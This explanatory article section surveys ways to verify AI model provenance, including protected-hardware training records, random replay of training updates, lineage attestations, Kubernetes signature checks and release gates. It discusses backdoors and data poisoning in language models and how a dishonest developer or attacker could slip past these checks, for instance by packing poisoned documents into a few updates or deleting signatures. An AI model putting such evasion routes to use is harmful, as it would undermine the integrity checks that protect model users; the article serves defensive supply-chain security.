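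### Training inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor measures the software that starts there and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the hardware, so an outsider can confirm which program ran.

*Laminator* (2024) applied this to training. Its proof of training is a signature that ties together the hashes of the finished model, its architecture, the training data and the training configuration. AICert takes a similar approach. According to Erfan and colleagues, it produces a hardware-backed record of the configuration, dataset hashes and outputs.

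Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, extended the idea from a single training run to the whole life of a model. Their system works as follows:

1. Before a step begins, it checks the hashes and signatures of the datasets and models that go in.
2. The step runs inside the protected environment, while a companion program records the settings and changes to the model.
3. The environment signs a record of the inputs, the software and the output.
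4. The record goes into a public log based on Sigstore's Rekor, together with the hashes of the records for all the inputs.

Protected memory would help if an intruder took over a training cluster, because the intruder couldn't access it. The intruder could still replace the training program before it starts. The program's measurement would reveal the replacement only if somebody had approved the genuine program and stored its measurement for comparison.

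In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results, with base models of about 2 billion weights. These jobs are small compared with training a large chat model from scratch. Atlas had limited support for verifying graphics processors, which do most of the computation in large training runs, and training across many machines was left for later. Newer NVIDIA processors offer protected computing, which may remove part of this obstacle.

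Users also have to trust the chip maker, the operator of the log and whoever checks the records. Spoczynski and colleagues excluded physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that writes a signed AIBOM while it trains a model. Because the platform calculates the hashes of the dataset and the model itself, the AIBOM doesn't depend on what a publisher later types into a model card. To keep customers from falsifying the record, the platform has them choose from approved training workflows instead of running their own code. These workflows currently cover only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) in TensorFlow, so a developer of chat models couldn't use the platform. The record is also only as trustworthy as the platform's operator, and the paper suggests that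 a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

### Replaying one step in a hundred

Random checks of a finished model can't verify its training, but random checks during training can. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that repeats a small share of the updates to the weights while the training is still running:

1. Before each update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running values that steer the updates) and a hash of the training text.
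2. After the update, it records the new weights and state in the same way.
3. It adds these records to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain.
4. For about 1% of the updates, it returns to the earlier weights, repeats the update with the declared program and text, and compares the results.
5. An outside verifier later checks the chain and confirms that the published model has a fingerprint recorded in it.

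Each replay starts from the weights of a single step, so small rounding differences cannot build up as they do when someone repeats a whole training run.

The fingerprint has to take little compute, since the system calculates it at every update. The system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers and hashes the results. For a model with only two weights, 3 and 5, and the fixed numbers 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. If an attacker changes the 3 to a 4, the result becomes 6.4. To keep it at 5.8, the attacker has to change both weights, for example to 3.8 and 4.4. In a real model, a change that leaves all the results intact has to involve a large number of weights. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered version they reported.

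How likely the replays are to catch a cheating developer depends on the number of false updates. If the system repeats each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*:

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

In the experiments, the system almost always detected secretly added, removed or swapped training text in the amounts that known poisoning attacks need. But Liu and Sharma spread these changes evenly over the training run. By the formula, a developer who put 250 secret documents into just three updates would have only about a 3% chance of being caught. Replaying 10% of the updates would raise that chance to 27% but would take more computation. The experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted in so few updates would survive the rest of the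 training.

At 1%, the system made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion weights on two graphics processors. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, require far more computation. According to Liu and Sharma, one such method needs just under a second per update for a network of only 10 million weights.

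The low overhead depends on a weaker security assumption. The program that signs the chain runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make it hard to copy or alter. A dishonest developer would have plenty of time to study it. Their proof assumes a stronger cryptographic link between the parts of the system than the version they measured has, so the measured speeds don't apply to the version the proof covers.

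### A perfect record of a poisoned model

The shop's model could pass every check and still have a backdoor if the declared training text included 250 poisoned documents. The conversion and quantization could give identical files on independent machines, protected hardware could sign the training record, and the replays could find no false updates. All of this evidence would be accurate, because the developer did train on those documents.

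Proof of origin doesn't show that a model behaves well. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), which proposes checking models before release, acknowledges that static checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors and that users need additional tests of behaviour. The web's provenance records don't show that code behaves well either, but a reviewer can follow an npm attestation to readable source code, whereas a model's attestation leads to a dataset that may be too large for anyone to read.

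The records become more useful once someone has found poisoned data. Liu and Sharma's chain lets an outsider with a copy of a suspicious document check whether the developer trained on it, even if the developer has published only the weights. With such chains, operators of image generators could have checked whether their models were trained on particular files from LAION-5B without asking the developers to publish the rest of the training data.

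### Lineage of merged and distilled models

Developers often make new models from old ones by merging them or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. A merged model can inherit a problem from any of the models it combines, and a distilled model can inherit one from the larger model or from the questions used to train it.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose lineage attestations for such cases. Each developer would sign a statement of what a model came from, in a form that software can check without revealing trade secrets. If the shop's chat model were a merge of models A and B, its attestation would list both by hash. If researchers later found poisoned data in A's training set, software could follow the links from A to the merged model, then to the volunteer's conversion and the shop.

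The proposal also covers decisions made during development. A developer might train ten candidate models and release the one that scores highest on a safety test. Changing the required score could lead to a different release even with the same training data, so the attestation would record the test and the required score.

Atlas already has the basic mechanism, since each of its records contains the hashes of the records for all verified inputs. But developers haven't agreed on how much each must disclose, to whom and in how much detail. Distillation is especially hard to trace because the larger model's weights never enter the smaller one. A developer who collected answers from a hosted model without disclosing it would leave no hash to follow.

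### Refusing an unsigned model at deployment

Large operators often run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers across many servers. Before a container starts, an admission controller can examine the request and refuse it, for instance because the container image has no valid signature. But a helper program usually downloads the model from a hub or cloud storage after the controller has approved the request, so the controller never examines the model file.

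*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* compares several ways to close this hole, partly through work on KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes:

- Operators can pack the model into a container image and attach it to the server as a read-only folder. The request then identifies the model by hash before anything starts. KServe has accepted this method into its code, although existing signature checkers need extra configuration to find the hash there.
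- Sigstore's model validation operator adds a small container that verifies the model's OMS signature before the server starts. Red Hat includes it in a commercial product. It checks only the workloads that someone has labelled for it, and it can't require one particular hash.
- The helper program could verify the hash or signature itself and stop if the check fails. KServe's contributors were still reviewing this proposal in July 2026.

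Hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, because the processor can calculate the hash faster than the data arrives. Hashing it in a separate pass after the download added 53%. The slow hashing that Spoczynski and Melara described is therefore mainly a problem for models that are already on the server.

For those, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hash calculation to the graphics processor, where the model has to go anyway. The paper reports hashing with SHA-3 up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for, hashing on the same equipment was at most about 30 times as fast. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, and the prototype runs only on NVIDIA hardware. It can also verify training data from several suppliers after the training program has shuffled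 it, which a single hash for a whole dataset doesn't allow.

A signature check is useful only if its rules are careful. If the server starts even when the signature is missing, an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. If the server accepts anything the right publisher has signed, the attacker can substitute an older, flawed version or a different model from the same publisher. The KServe proposal therefore also ties the check to the model's name and, where possible, its version. Its warning mode, which reports a failure but starts the model anyway, is meant only for the changeover. The check happens once, so a malicious container that shares the model's storage could alter the file afterwards.

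Speed may persuade operators to adopt image delivery even if they don't care about signatures. In one study, a new copy of a model was ready in 11.7 seconds when the server already had the 140 GB image, while the usual download took 40.7 minutes each time. But the first delivery to a server took about twice as long with an image as with the usual download. The results come from one machine with local storage. The study's author also wrote KServe's new delivery method, but the measurements and test programs are public.

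### Release gates

A release gate combines several kinds of evidence, while a signature check covers only one. In Tan and colleagues' design, a model must pass the gate before an organisation trains with it or runs it. The gate checks training claims, such as which datasets, code and settings produced the model, and release claims, such as its file format, scan results and required permissions. It allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review.

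The shop's quantized model would pass the format check, because GGUF contains no instructions to execute. If the volunteer hadn't signed it or supplied a training record, the gate would probably quarantine it and list what was missing. The same would happen to most models on Hugging Face, because few publishers sign their models or keep complete records. The shop's owner would then have to reject nearly everything or approve so many exceptions that they would soon stop reading them.

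Tan and colleagues have published a plan for testing the gate but no results. They intend to try it on a compromised package, malicious model files and models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, but a gate could maximise that score by quarantining every model. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models and measure how long reviews take, which will be more useful for judging whether the gate is practical.

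### A lockfile for the whole assistant

The lockfile that Cesarano and Monperrus propose for whole AI systems would pin each part of the assistant and record which parts belong together. No standard format exists yet. A simple version for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
model:
  sha256: 9b1d...
  derived_from: c7a4...
adapter:
  sha256: 52e0...
  requires_base: c7a4...
embedding_model:
  sha256: 40bd...
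index:
  sha256: e18f...
  requires_embedding_model: 40bd...
prompt:
  sha256: a6f3...
  expected_output: order-format-2
```

Before the assistant starts, a program would compare the entries. The adapter needs the base model c7a4, and the quantized model comes from c7a4, so they fit. If the owner updated the embedding model and its hash changed to 77c1, the program would find that the index still requires 40bd and would not start the assistant, so customers would never see the answers about tyre pressure that a mismatched index produces. The owner could also return to last month's assistant by restoring last month's lockfile and the files it lists.

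Some parts, such as an index that a script refreshes every night, change too often to have a single permanent hash. For these, the lockfile would refer to a saved snapshot.

Hosted models are the hardest part of the lockfile, because the provider controls how long a version stays available and what runs under that version's name. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider commits to a version and signs a record of exactly what it is serving. The shop could build the rest of the lockfile alone, but the provider would have to agree to this part.

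### Vulnerability records for models

The vulnerability records that Nguyen and colleagues propose for models would accompany AIBOMs, much as VEX statements accompany ordinary SBOMs.

A model's record would need more detail than a package's, because flaws in models spread in different ways. Malicious code in a pickle file normally disappears when someone loads the weights and saves them as GGUF, although it may already have run on that person's computer. A backdoor in the weights can survive the same conversion. A harmful chat template spreads only if the new publisher copies it. A scanner would raise many false alarms if it applied every warning to all models derived from a flawed one, but it would miss inherited backdoors if it ignored those models.

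The record should also describe when the flaw matters. A project that loads only the safetensors version of a model has little reason to worry about the pickle version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a scanner read the project's code to find out which loading function it uses and whether the protective options are on. They expect this scanner to take a lot of work to maintain because AI libraries change quickly.

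A few download functions would be good places to show the warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects using Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other libraries often end up calling the same Hugging Face functions to fetch a model. If those functions looked up the records, developers would see a warning without installing a scanner. The records would have to be more accurate than the database of flagged models that the researchers used, or developers would soon ignore the warnings.

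### Standards and timing

Signature checks can spread first, because the OMS format they rely on reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Standards for recording how a model was trained are at an earlier stage. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on March 31, covers training data, weights, quantization and deployment. Under the draft, providers would also sign each answer a model produces, so a customer could see which version of a hosted model had answered, if the provider signed honestly.

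The draft was due to expire on October 2, 2026, since such drafts lapse after about six months unless their authors renew them. Anyone can submit one, so its existence doesn't mean that the IETF supports it. A narrower draft from February, IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), defines standard fields that an AI agent's software could use to prove to another system the integrity of its weights and the origin of its training data.

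Size is the main obstacle for the training methods. Cesarano and Monperrus consider both protected hardware and statistical checks promising but note that neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs. The largest model in the published tests has around 2 billion weights, less than a third the size of the shop's 7-billion-weight model.

Even a finished feature takes time to reach users. Kubernetes added the ability to attach an image as a folder in version 1.31, turned it on by default in 1.35 and declared it stable in 1.36. Kubernetes releases about three versions a year, so this took nearly two years. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* predicts that many working installations will lack the feature for years to come because their operators upgrade slowly. The paper's fallback for these installations downloads the image the old way, but an admission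 controller can't verify files downloaded that way.
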